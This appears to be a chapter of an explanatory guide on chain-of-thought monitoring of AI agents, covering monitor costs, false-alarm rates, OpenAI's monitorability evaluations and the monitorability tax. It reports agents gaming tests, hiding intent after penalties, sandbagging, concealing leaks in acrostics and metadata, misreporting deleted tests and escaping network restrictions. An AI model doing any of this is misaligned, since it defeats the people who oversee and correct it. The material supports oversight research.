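Unrequested changes are harder to interpret. They can mean that the agent had time to do more than it was asked, but in Latitude's test they were most common at low effort, where the agent hadn't read enough to see that a small fix would do. Long runs are also hard to interpret. Among Latitude's 13 attempts at max effort, the failures used a median of 10,535 output tokens and the successes 8,282, possibly because the agent struggled more in the runs that it failed. In either case, the user can rerun the task a few times one effort level up and one level down, with an explicit limit on what the agent may change.

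## Deciding how much of the reasoning to supervise

The record of a run contains the signs of a badly chosen effort level and many signs of misbehaviour. But higher effort makes the record longer, and a common objection is that supervising every thought takes too many resources. Some people mean that a developer lacks the resources to reward each reasoning step in training. Others mean that a person can't steer an agent turn by turn, or that a monitor can't read all the reasoning while the agent works.

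Cost is often a good reason not to steer a model's reasoning, but it is usually not a good reason to skip monitoring, because a model can read the reasoning for less than it cost to generate. Supervising the reasoning during training is expensive, but the effect on the reasoning is a bigger worry.

### Rewarding each step in training

Process supervision scores each step of a model's reasoning during training, while outcome supervision scores only the final result. The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake in a solution.

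Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, a model that scores text. They trained another only on whether the final answer was right. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

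The argument for process supervision is that a final score gives little information about where the reasoning went wrong. If an agent fails after 100 steps, outcome supervision marks down all of them, even if 99 of them were sound. It also rewards a correct answer reached through two mistakes that cancelled out. Step labels locate the error and reward reasoning that a person has checked and accepted.

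However, Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek's report on R1 gave three reasons why step rewards hadn't helped in training. First, a single step is hard to define outside well-defined problems. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer tends to produce text that scores well without being better reasoning. But Raschka describes step rewards as an active area of research, so the question isn't settled.

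Rewarding steps also means training on the chain of thought, which could make it less useful for monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, acknowledges this conflict in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief leaves open the possibility that process supervision is the right approach even if it makes monitoring harder.

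The developer pays the full cost of step labels once, before release, so that cost gives the person running the finished agent no reason not to read its reasoning.

### Steering the agent turn by turn

Advice to stop supervising closely often comes from guides to coding agents. In its April 2026 guidance on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic recommends treating the model like a capable engineer to whom the user delegates work, rather than a programming partner the user guides line by line. It advises users to describe the whole task in the first message, including its purpose, constraints, acceptance criteria and relevant files, and to batch questions because every user turn adds reasoning.

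Waiting for a person also makes a run slower and more expensive. If an agent stops ten times and the user takes ten minutes to reply each time, the run takes 100 minutes longer and a five-minute cache expires at every stop. With 300,000 tokens of conversation on Claude Opus 5.5, the ten cache misses would add about $14.

There is still a good case for steering, since an early correction stops the agent from building on a mistake. According to the same guidance, the additional reasoning that Opus 4.7 does after user turns also improves its coherence, its code and how well it follows instructions over a long session.

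But most turns in a well-specified task don't contain a decision that needs a person. A user can get much of the benefit by stopping the agent only where a correction would matter most. For the overnight move of customer records, that could mean approving the plan at the start and the switch to the new database at the end.

Anthropic's guidance covers how often to interrupt the agent, not whether anyone should read its reasoning, so it doesn't support the claim that reading is too expensive. It recommends running without frequent check-ins only for tasks where the user trusts the model to act safely. A user who delegates a whole task can still have a monitor read everything the agent writes.

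### What it costs to read everything

Suppose a long run produces two million reasoning tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 1.5 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 100 hours. At $60 an hour, reading one run would cost $6,000.

A model can read the reasoning for about $9. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 reads it in 20 parts of 100,000 tokens, and for each part also reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and writes 2,000 tokens of analysis. At the prices given earlier, each part costs $0.46 and the whole run costs $9.20, which adds 23% to the $40 cost of generating the reasoning.

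| Reader | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person at $60 an hour | Reads the reasoning once | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reads the reasoning once, in 20 parts | $9.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reads the reasoning, actions and tool results once, in 60 parts | About $28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rereads the latest 100,000 tokens of reasoning after each of 1,000 requests | About $400 |

The third row assumes the same mix of text as the cheaper example bill, where reasoning made up a third of what each request added to the conversation. The last row is expensive because the monitor reads most of the text about 50 times. Caching doesn't help much, since the window moves forward and its opening text changes with every request. How often the monitor rereads old text can affect the cost far more than whether it reads all of the text.

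If the monitor reads each part only once, a deletion in part 15 may look harmless because the monitor's input no longer includes the agent's promise in part 2 to leave those files alone. One remedy is to include the original task and a short running summary with each part. A few thousand extra tokens per part would add less than a dollar to the cost of the run.

The monitor's effort level also affects the price. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak monitor overseeing a strong agent did better with more computation, and gained more from it when it could read the agent's chain of thought. In the example, raising the analysis from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per part would add $3.20, which is small next to the $40 for the reasoning.

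OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. The figure is close to the 23% above partly by luck, because OpenAI doesn't have a large model read every token. It runs small detectors on the model's internal activity at each token, and they pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use progressively more computation to examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the order of events.

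Finding out what happened after an incident costs much more than routine reading. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the help of AI. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits. At $9.20 each, reading 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens once would cost about $12,000, but METR had more material than that and many questions to answer from it. Afterward, METR still had some doubt about whether its AI tools had described the agents' behavior accurately.

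Supervising reasoning also carries privacy risks. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each use of a model affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology. An agent's reasoning can repeat customer records, private messages or passwords from the files it opens. If a company sends all of that reasoning to a second vendor's model, the information could leak from there too.

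### False alarms

Even a cheap monitor can take up hours of a reviewer's time if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is bad, and that the monitor catches it but also flags 1% of good runs. For every 10,000 runs, it will flag the bad one and about 100 good ones. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert will need about 25 hours to check them all, and will probably dismiss dozens of false alerts before reaching the bad run.

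The same monitor is far more useful when misbehaviour is common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of it evading oversight. If 2% of 10,000 runs are bad, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that flags all 200 bad runs also flags 98 good ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts are correct.

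A false-alarm rate of 1% per run is also hard to achieve on long tasks. If a monitor judges each request separately and wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 9.5% of good runs with 100 requests will trigger at least one alert. To stay at 1% per run, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one request in 10,000. Anyone comparing monitors therefore needs to know whether the advertised rate is per request or per run.

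Honest failures add to the problem, because an agent that tries odd workarounds and then gives up can look like one that is cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell the difference. Each monitor judged recorded runs using different amounts of information, such as only the task and the agent's final report, or those plus the complete log of actions and results. A more capable monitor distinguished cheating from honest failure better. The study's target was to flag no more than 20% of honest failures, so some research is still far from the 1% in the example. At a 20% rate, an agent that fails honestly on 40% of its tasks would produce eight false alarms per 100 runs, before counting any on successful runs.

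Reasoning creates another kind of false alarm. If an agent mentions that it could skip the tests but decides not to, a monitor that reacts to the mention will flag it anyway. The monitor can't trust a stated refusal either, since Zhang describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. It has to compare the reasoning with the actions that followed.

A second check can remove many false alarms before a person sees them. If a more capable monitor rereads the 101 flagged runs and clears 95% of the good ones, about five good runs remain for each bad one. Reading 101 runs at $9.20 each costs $929, compared with $1,500 for 25 hours of a reviewer's time. The real reduction will probably be smaller, because different monitors often misjudge the same text. The second monitor may also clear the bad run, so whoever sets up the system should test it on runs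 known to be bad.

### Reading bad thoughts and punishing them

OpenAI's best-known experiment on chain-of-thought monitoring, reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), is often taken as a warning against close supervision. A reasoning model was being trained on coding tasks in which it received a partly finished repository and had to make all the tests pass. It sometimes cheated by interfering with the tests, and it often wrote this plainly in its reasoning.

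GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, served as the monitor. It caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and the actions than when it could read only the actions. The model being trained found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. OpenAI's researchers noticed both and fixed the flaws that allowed them, and the rate of cheating then fell sharply.

The researchers then used the monitor in training, lowering the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less than before and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed nearly all of the remaining cheating because the reasoning no longer showed the model's intent.

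A simple example shows why both things happened. Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, triggering the monitor subtracts 0.9, and an honest attempt at a hard task passes 30% of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

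Without the penalty, cheating gets more reward than an honest attempt, and hiding it brings no advantage. The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than an honest attempt, so some cheating stops. Hidden cheating still gets the highest reward, so training makes it more common whenever it occurs.

Penalising reasoning that reveals cheating makes open cheating less rewarding than hidden cheating. If a monitor instead reads the reasoning and reports to a person, and its verdict never affects the reward, monitoring adds no incentive for the agent to leave cheating out of its reasoning, though the length penalty described earlier still creates a weaker incentive to do so. The person can then fix the faulty test, tighten the agent's permissions or stop the run. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning should stay free of strong training pressure so that monitors could keep reading it.

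The experiment doesn't show that a penalised model can hide from every kind of monitor, because the monitor in this part of the work couldn't see the model's actions. OpenAI's researchers withheld them to study the effect on the reasoning alone. In one published example, the reasoning is an unremarkable discussion of a bug, but the code change removes the check that the test was supposed to make. A monitor that read the change would have had a good chance of noticing the missing check.

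A developer who only reads a model's reasoning can still favour models that reveal less in it, even without including the monitor in the reward. For example, the developer might discard every version that triggers the monitor and release one that doesn't. OpenAI found that light pressure on the reasoning can improve a model's abilities and behaviour, but it warns that developers would struggle to tell when the model had started to hide its intent. A company that fine-tunes its own model can avoid much of this risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and the training examples.

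Someone who only runs a finished model doesn't face this problem, because reading a transcript leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the experiment. Before the summer of 2026, it didn't monitor every training run that used tools. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response.

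### Who can read the reasoning

How much of the reasoning anyone can supervise depends on what the developer lets them see. Developers of closed models usually return a summary of the reasoning or none of it, depending on the model and settings.

| Reader | Reasoning | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Full text | Actions, results and the model's internal activity |
| An outside investigator with the developer's agreement | Full text, as METR had | Whatever the agreement covers |
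| A customer using a closed model | A summary or nothing | Actions and results that the customer's own software records |
| Someone running an open-weight model | Full text | Actions, results and the model's internal activity |

Developers have commercial reasons to hide the full text, since competitors could train on it. Hiding it can also be safer, because unrestricted reasoning may contain material that breaks the developer's rules for users, as OpenAI noted in 2025. Training the model to reason politely would mean training directly on the chain of thought, so OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean the text before users see it. This leaves the original intact for the developer's monitor, but the cleaned version may omit a sentence that a customer's monitor needs.

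Anthropic's customers can at least use the token counts in their usage records to estimate how much of the reasoning they aren't seeing. If a request used 3,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 150, the customer's monitor receives text 5% as long as the original. Finding nothing suspicious in a summary that short is only weak evidence that the full reasoning contained nothing suspicious.

The vendor's monitoring doesn't fill this gap completely. OpenAI's investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. They have no reason to know that a customer has told its agent not to touch the billing module. Customers have to enforce such rules themselves, mainly by checking the agent's actions.

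The action log then has to be trustworthy. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and should protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as other security software. Rein says recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current agents are still fairly bad at concealing what they do. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the computer hosting the agent recorded the actions, and the monitor's input marked the agent's own text as untrusted. A customer can similarly keep the log on a system that the agent has no permission to change.

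### Choosing what to read

The table compares four ways to oversee the run that has two million reasoning tokens, using the prices above. The third option assumes two risky actions per run, with the monitor reading 100,000 tokens around each.

| Option | Average reading cost per run | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | $9.20 | Minutes if the monitor reads during the run, longer if it waits for the end | Misbehaviour that the record doesn't reveal or the monitor misjudges |
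| Read a random 5% of runs | $0.46 | Until someone reviews the sample | About 95% of bad runs |
| Read when an action looks risky | $0.92 | Short, if the agent waits for the verdict before acting | Harm that involves no risky-looking action, such as a false progress report |
| Check results only | None | Until the run ends | How the agent got the result, and any damage outside the checks |

Checking results takes the least effort and every long task should include it, but it can't show how the agent succeeded. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solutions to its tasks, its code still passed the tests. The agent's own report can leave this information out too. In a session Zhang describes, an agent announced that it had converted a set of integration tests, but its summary didn't mention that it had deleted one it couldn't convert. The agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning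 just before.

Random sampling works well for measuring common problems. If 2% of runs are bad, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If one run in 10,000 is bad, the sample needs about 30,000 runs to have the same chance, so a small sample will almost certainly miss rare problems.

Sampling might also discourage misbehaviour. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from an old result in the economics of crime, which is that misconduct doesn't pay when the chance of punishment times its size is greater than the gain:

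$$q \times S > G$$

If an agent gains 1 from cheating and an audit has a 1% chance of catching it, a penalty above 100 is enough to deter it. People can't pay unlimited fines, but a developer can write any penalty into an AI agent's training objective, so audits could be rare. In one economic model, this works for every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. If agents can erase evidence, the developer has to reduce what they gain from cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping.

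This argument is little help to someone who runs a finished model, because they can't add a penalty to its training. For developers, it raises the same problem as OpenAI's experiment. Gans and Holden find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden, so a developer who wants audits to deter cheating has good reason to base penalties on recorded actions, not the reasoning.

Having the monitor read only the reasoning around risky actions costs a tenth as much as having it read everything, and it covers the steps where a mistake would do the most damage. Deleting data, using a password, changing permissions, editing a test and sending something outside the company are sensible triggers. If an action can't be undone, the software should hold it until the monitor has finished.

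An alert that arrives after a session ends may be too late. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that in March OpenAI's system reviewed coding sessions only after they ended. By August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours, so a faster monitor would have helped little. Someone setting up monitoring should decide in advance who can stop a run, and have the software pause it if that person doesn't respond.

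Reading everything makes sense when bad runs are common or very costly. Let *m* be the price of monitoring a run, *b* the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, *f* its false-alarm rate, *r* the cost of reviewing an alert and *H* the harm avoided by catching a bad run. Monitoring pays for itself if:

$$m + [b\,d + (1-b)f]\,r < b\,d\,H$$

If 2% of runs are bad, reading everything with a monitor that costs $9.20 per run is worth the money when catching a bad run saves more than about $480. This assumes that the monitor catches every bad run, that its false-alarm rate is 1%, and that each review costs $15. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, the saving has to exceed about $94,000. Reviewing alerts then adds only $0.15 to the average cost per run, so a cheaper monitor would save more money than a lower false-alarm rate.

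No monitor catches everything, even when it covers the whole run. In a July 2026 account of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI reported that new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that the ones they missed were all low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low severity was partly due to luck. Limits on what the agent can access remain necessary however much of the run is monitored.

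For the `auth.ts` fix, checking the tests and the code change is probably enough. The overnight database move justifies more, starting with a monitor that must approve each irreversible action. If the company runs such jobs regularly, it can also have a monitor read a random sample of runs in full, then read every run if the sample turns up problems.

A comparison of effort levels should also include the cost of monitoring. In the earlier example bill, going from 1,000 to 3,000 reasoning tokens per request added $6.93 to the cost of the run. Having Opus 5.5 read all the reasoning once would add another $0.80 in input costs to that difference.

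## Measuring whether more effort makes a model easier to monitor

In OpenAI's tests, higher effort usually makes a model easier to monitor because the model writes longer reasoning. The length of the reasoning is a better predictor of this than the name of the effort level, but some behaviour stays hard to detect however long the reasoning is.

### Why hard problems need written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why written reasoning might reveal what a model is doing. Its argument starts with the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only as a written token, which enters at the first layer on the next pass.

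The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each able to do one step of a calculation. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten passes, and the model has to write down its intermediate results to carry them from one pass to the next. Real layers don't divide the work this neatly, but any long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the written reasoning at some point.

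Korbak and colleagues use "necessity to think out loud" for cases where a model can't do a task without writing down its reasoning. Models also have a propensity to think out loud, and often write down reasoning they don't need. Necessity is the better basis for monitoring, because training pressures such as a length penalty can weaken the propensity.

The argument applies best to misbehaviour that takes planning. To copy a customer database without being noticed, an agent has to work out which systems keep logs and in what order to act, whereas it can delete a failing test with hardly any thought. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions require little reasoning, and that even on a hard task the written reasoning could contain only the harmless part of the model's thinking.

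Effort therefore mostly affects the reasoning a model writes by habit. To solve a problem that needs 1,000 dependent steps, a model must write out reasoning at every effort level, and it will fail if it writes too little. Extra effort adds text beyond that minimum, and the necessity argument does not guarantee what that text will reveal.

Researchers tested the argument in 2025 by adding hints to questions, then checking whether a model's answer followed the hint and whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models usually did not mention using a hint when it was easy to use. Dhoot later repeated the work on 11 models from six families. The rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it was far above the baseline for simple hints but close to it for hints that required computation.

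METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and doesn't expect it to record every step. Its experiments suggested that the scratchpad might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding, from the same year, that reasoning was less faithful on average when the question was harder. But a hint that gives away the answer is easy to use however hard the question is, so the model could follow it without writing about it. The necessity argument depends on how hard the monitored behaviour is, which can differ from how hard the task is.

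*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) is a more serious challenge. The researchers looked for hard classification problems on which a model gives the target answer less than 1% of the time without written reasoning, so it can't have settled on the answer first and invented the reasons afterwards. They also required individual details of the problem to have a large effect on the answer, then tested whether a monitor could detect that effect. As the title indicates, monitoring can still fail. The text has to contain steps that lead to the answer, but it may leave out something that pushed the model towards it.

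### How OpenAI scores monitorability

The most detailed measurements come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI summarises in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper presents 13 evaluations of three types, run in 24 environments.

| Type of test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
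| Process | They choose a problem with few valid solutions, such as one that only certain theorems can solve | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | They choose a task whose result they can check reliably, such as a coding task on which the model might cheat | Whether the result has the property, in this case cheating |

Some of the tests check for bias, lying or excessive agreement with the user. Others involve no misbehaviour, so they are useful for models that rarely misbehave.

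The monitor can receive the agent's reasoning alone, its actions and final answers alone, or everything it wrote. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol at an effort setting between high and xhigh. Scores from the two reports aren't directly comparable, because a better monitor can raise the score of an unchanged agent.

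The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

OpenAI calls the score g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
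| Flags 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of good ones | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flags half of all runs at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If 2% of runs are bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its score is 0.

Two monitors with the same score can also raise different numbers of false alarms, which matters to whoever reviews the alerts. A monitor with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 scores 0.72, the same as the monitor in the first row of the table. On 10,000 runs of which 2% are bad, it raises 980 false alarms, while the monitor in the first row raises 1,960. Anyone who uses the score should therefore keep the two rates as well.

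In intervention tests, the model might choose the hinted answer even without the hint, so the researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hinted answer appears in 70% of the runs with the hint and 20% of the runs without it, the hint added 50 percentage points, so it accounts for about five in seven of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint. The score takes this share into account.

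In the original paper, OpenAI kept every question on which the hint seemed to raise the rate, but a hint with no effect will seem to do so by chance about half the time. The monitor then gets a lower score for missing an influence that never existed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, fixed this by splitting each set of 30 answers in two, using 18 to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score.

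For example, a question passes if the hinted answer appears in 12 of 18 runs with the hint and 5 of 18 without. It fails if the counts are 9 and 5, because chance could easily explain that difference. Selecting questions with one set of answers and scoring them with another prevents the same chance result from both qualifying a question and distorting its score.

### What the tests found

OpenAI found that monitorability generally improves as models think for longer. It tested its own models as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The trend appeared again in its later system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. These repeated results make the trend more credible, though OpenAI ran all the tests itself with much the same suite.

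The benefit varies between tests. OpenAI rates most leading reasoning models as fairly monitorable, but its own models scored very low on Scruples. In this test, the prompt suggests a wrong moral judgement, and the monitor has to detect the suggestion's influence on the model. Going along with a suggestion takes little reasoning, so the low scores fit the necessity argument.

In almost every setting OpenAI tried, monitors that could read the reasoning did far better than monitors that had only actions and final answers. A higher monitoring score without access to the reasoning doesn't always mean that the agent is more open. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in this condition, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged the hint or other intervention. But in ShadeArena, where the agent has a secret side task, Astra scored higher because it hid its leaks badly. Both models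 leaked the same confidential figures, but OpenAI found that Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them in places such as acrostics and image metadata.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability at the scale OpenAI tested. Over two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. Two runs are too few to rule out a decline in larger ones, and there are reasons to expect one, such as length limits that reward a model for writing less.

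One test in the original paper, on sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers), did show a late drop. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to chance: by about step 600, the instruction to sandbag had almost no effect, so most of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging for the monitor to detect. With the corrected method, too few questions qualify after that point for OpenAI to report a score.

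OpenAI also accidentally graded the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning for models before GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would damage monitorability.

These results may not hold for future models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are already weakening.

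### Separating length from effort

Within one model, reasoning gets longer as the effort level rises, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps the monitor. Comparing two models at the same effort level is more informative. OpenAI found that at medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scores lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every environment. Astra also writes much shorter reasoning at that level, and more often writes almost none. Much of the difference in scores disappears when the reasoning compared is of similar length.

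| Environment | Astra's gap behind Sol at longer, matched lengths | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| ShadeArena | Largely closes | Astra's shorter reasoning left out evidence that the monitor needed |
| Health queries with missing evidence | Largely closes | The same |
| Impossible coding tasks | Largely closes, but remains at short lengths | Astra often describes a workaround as normal restructuring, while Sol says more openly that it is bypassing a constraint |
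| Health queries with a patient's opinion | Remains | Astra gives an independent-looking reason for an answer that the intervention had shifted |
| Destructive actions | Remains | The same |

Someone who upgrades from Sol to Astra and keeps the medium setting will therefore probably give the monitor less reasoning to read. Raising Astra's effort should recover much of the loss, because it lengthens the reasoning. More effort won't help much when the model writes a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

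OpenAI runs the same tasks at every effort level, so a simple difference in task difficulty can't explain why higher levels score better on monitorability. Difficulty could still explain part of the link between length and monitorability, because hard problems make a model write more and also force more of the important steps into the text. It could produce the whole link if researchers only compared easy tasks with hard ones.

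Changing the effort level can change which runs contain cheating. At high effort, an agent may honestly solve some tasks that it would have cheated on at low effort. The remaining cheating is then on harder tasks, where it may take more planning and leave more evidence. The agent may also cheat in a different and more obvious way when it works for longer.

OpenAI's experiment with follow-up questions avoids this problem. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a question such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully, then gave the monitor both the original and the new reasoning. Monitoring improved, especially for low-effort runs, and improved further when they repeated the question. The model had already answered, so neither task difficulty nor a change in behaviour can explain the gain.

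This is good evidence that additional reasoning can contain useful information, but it isn't quite a test of higher effort. The follow-up questions were about the specific behaviour the monitor was meant to detect, while higher effort leaves the content of the extra reasoning up to the model. The models' replies also helped less than the reasoning behind them, so asking an agent whether it cheated and reading only its reply would lose much of the benefit. OpenAI tried only a few question formats and calls the results preliminary.

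Shortening the reasoning can also reduce monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes three kinds of training that made models' reasoning less monitorable: compressing the reasoning, training the model to evade a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Bakker and Anwar then rewarded reasoning that was more informative about the model's own output, and monitorability improved in all three cases. Their reward uses no monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to evade one. The result suggests that developers can improve the content of a model's reasoning as well as adjust its length.

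The amount of text can also stay the same while monitorability changes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that send information through the same layers several times before writing each token, which lets them do more computation without writing more text. Going from four loops to eight left the length of the reasoning roughly unchanged on most tasks. Across 32 comparisons, changes in length correlated only weakly with changes in monitorability (about 0.25, not statistically significant). Changes in the models' success rates didn't explain the changes in monitorability either. Counting reasoning tokens therefore can't replace testing a monitor.

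### The monitorability tax

A user can sometimes get the same capability from a large model at low effort or a smaller model at higher effort. To compare the two, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and measured their capability and monitorability at many effort levels.

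The smaller models at higher effort were generally easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A smaller model has to write out more of the same solution, but it also needs far more tokens. The extra computation this takes is called the monitorability tax. OpenAI sometimes also uses the term for the small loss of capability that can come with switching to a smaller model, but the two are easier to weigh separately.

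OpenAI's summary plots this trade-off but doesn't give the scores, so the following numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a token from the large model takes four times as much computation as one from the small model, and that the monitor clears 90% of good runs in every case.

| Option | Tokens per task | Computation, in small-model tokens | Price | Tasks solved | Bad runs caught | Score |
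|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 2,000 | 8,000 | $2 | 60% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Large model, higher effort | 6,000 | 24,000 | $6 | 63% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Small model, high effort | 24,000 | 24,000 | $6 | 60% | 80% | 0.72 |

Moving from the first option to the third triples the bill and solves no more tasks, so the monitorability tax is $4. In return, the monitor catches 80% of bad runs instead of 50%. If *b* is the share of runs that are bad, Δ*d* the increase in the share that the monitor catches, and *H* the harm avoided by catching one, the tax is worth paying when:

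$$\text{tax} < b \times \Delta d \times H$$

If 2% of runs are bad, the extra catches are worth 0.006 × *H* per run, so the switch pays for itself when catching a bad run saves more than about $667. A catch could easily save that much when an agent moves customer records overnight, but probably not when it fixes `auth.ts` in a disposable copy of the code.

The large model at higher effort also costs $6. Choosing the small model instead lowers the success rate by three percentage points but raises the share of bad runs caught by 20 percentage points. If 2% of runs are bad, as before, the small model is the better choice when catching a bad run saves more than 7.5 times the cost of an ordinary failure.

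The calculation assumes that both models misbehave equally often, and a user would have to check this. It also leaves out the cost of running the monitor, but having Claude Opus 5.5 read another 22,000 tokens costs only about nine cents. Waiting time could matter more. At 80 tokens per second, 24,000 tokens take five minutes and 2,000 take 25 seconds. Small models usually generate text faster, but rarely the twelve times faster needed to make up the difference. OpenAI didn't include this delay in its comparison.

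OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well, possibly because of random variation in training. OpenAI also measured capability on mathematics, science and programming problems similar to those used in training, so the results may not carry over to long agent tasks. A smaller model may also be unable to do the job at any effort setting, as GPT-5.6 Luna failed most of its Rails runs even at max effort.

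Commercial models also differ in more than size. Anthropic may have trained Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 differently, so Haiku 5.5 at high effort isn't necessarily easier to monitor than Opus 5.5 at low effort. The comparison gives users a reason to include a smaller model in their own tests, but they can't use it to predict which model will be easier to monitor.

### Adding a monitoring score to an effort sweep

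In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets and the code that calculates the score, but left out some tests that depend on private or restricted data. The release also includes a program that simulates a complete evaluation using made-up model and monitor outputs, which OpenAI doesn't support. Users therefore have to write the code that connects their own agent and monitor.

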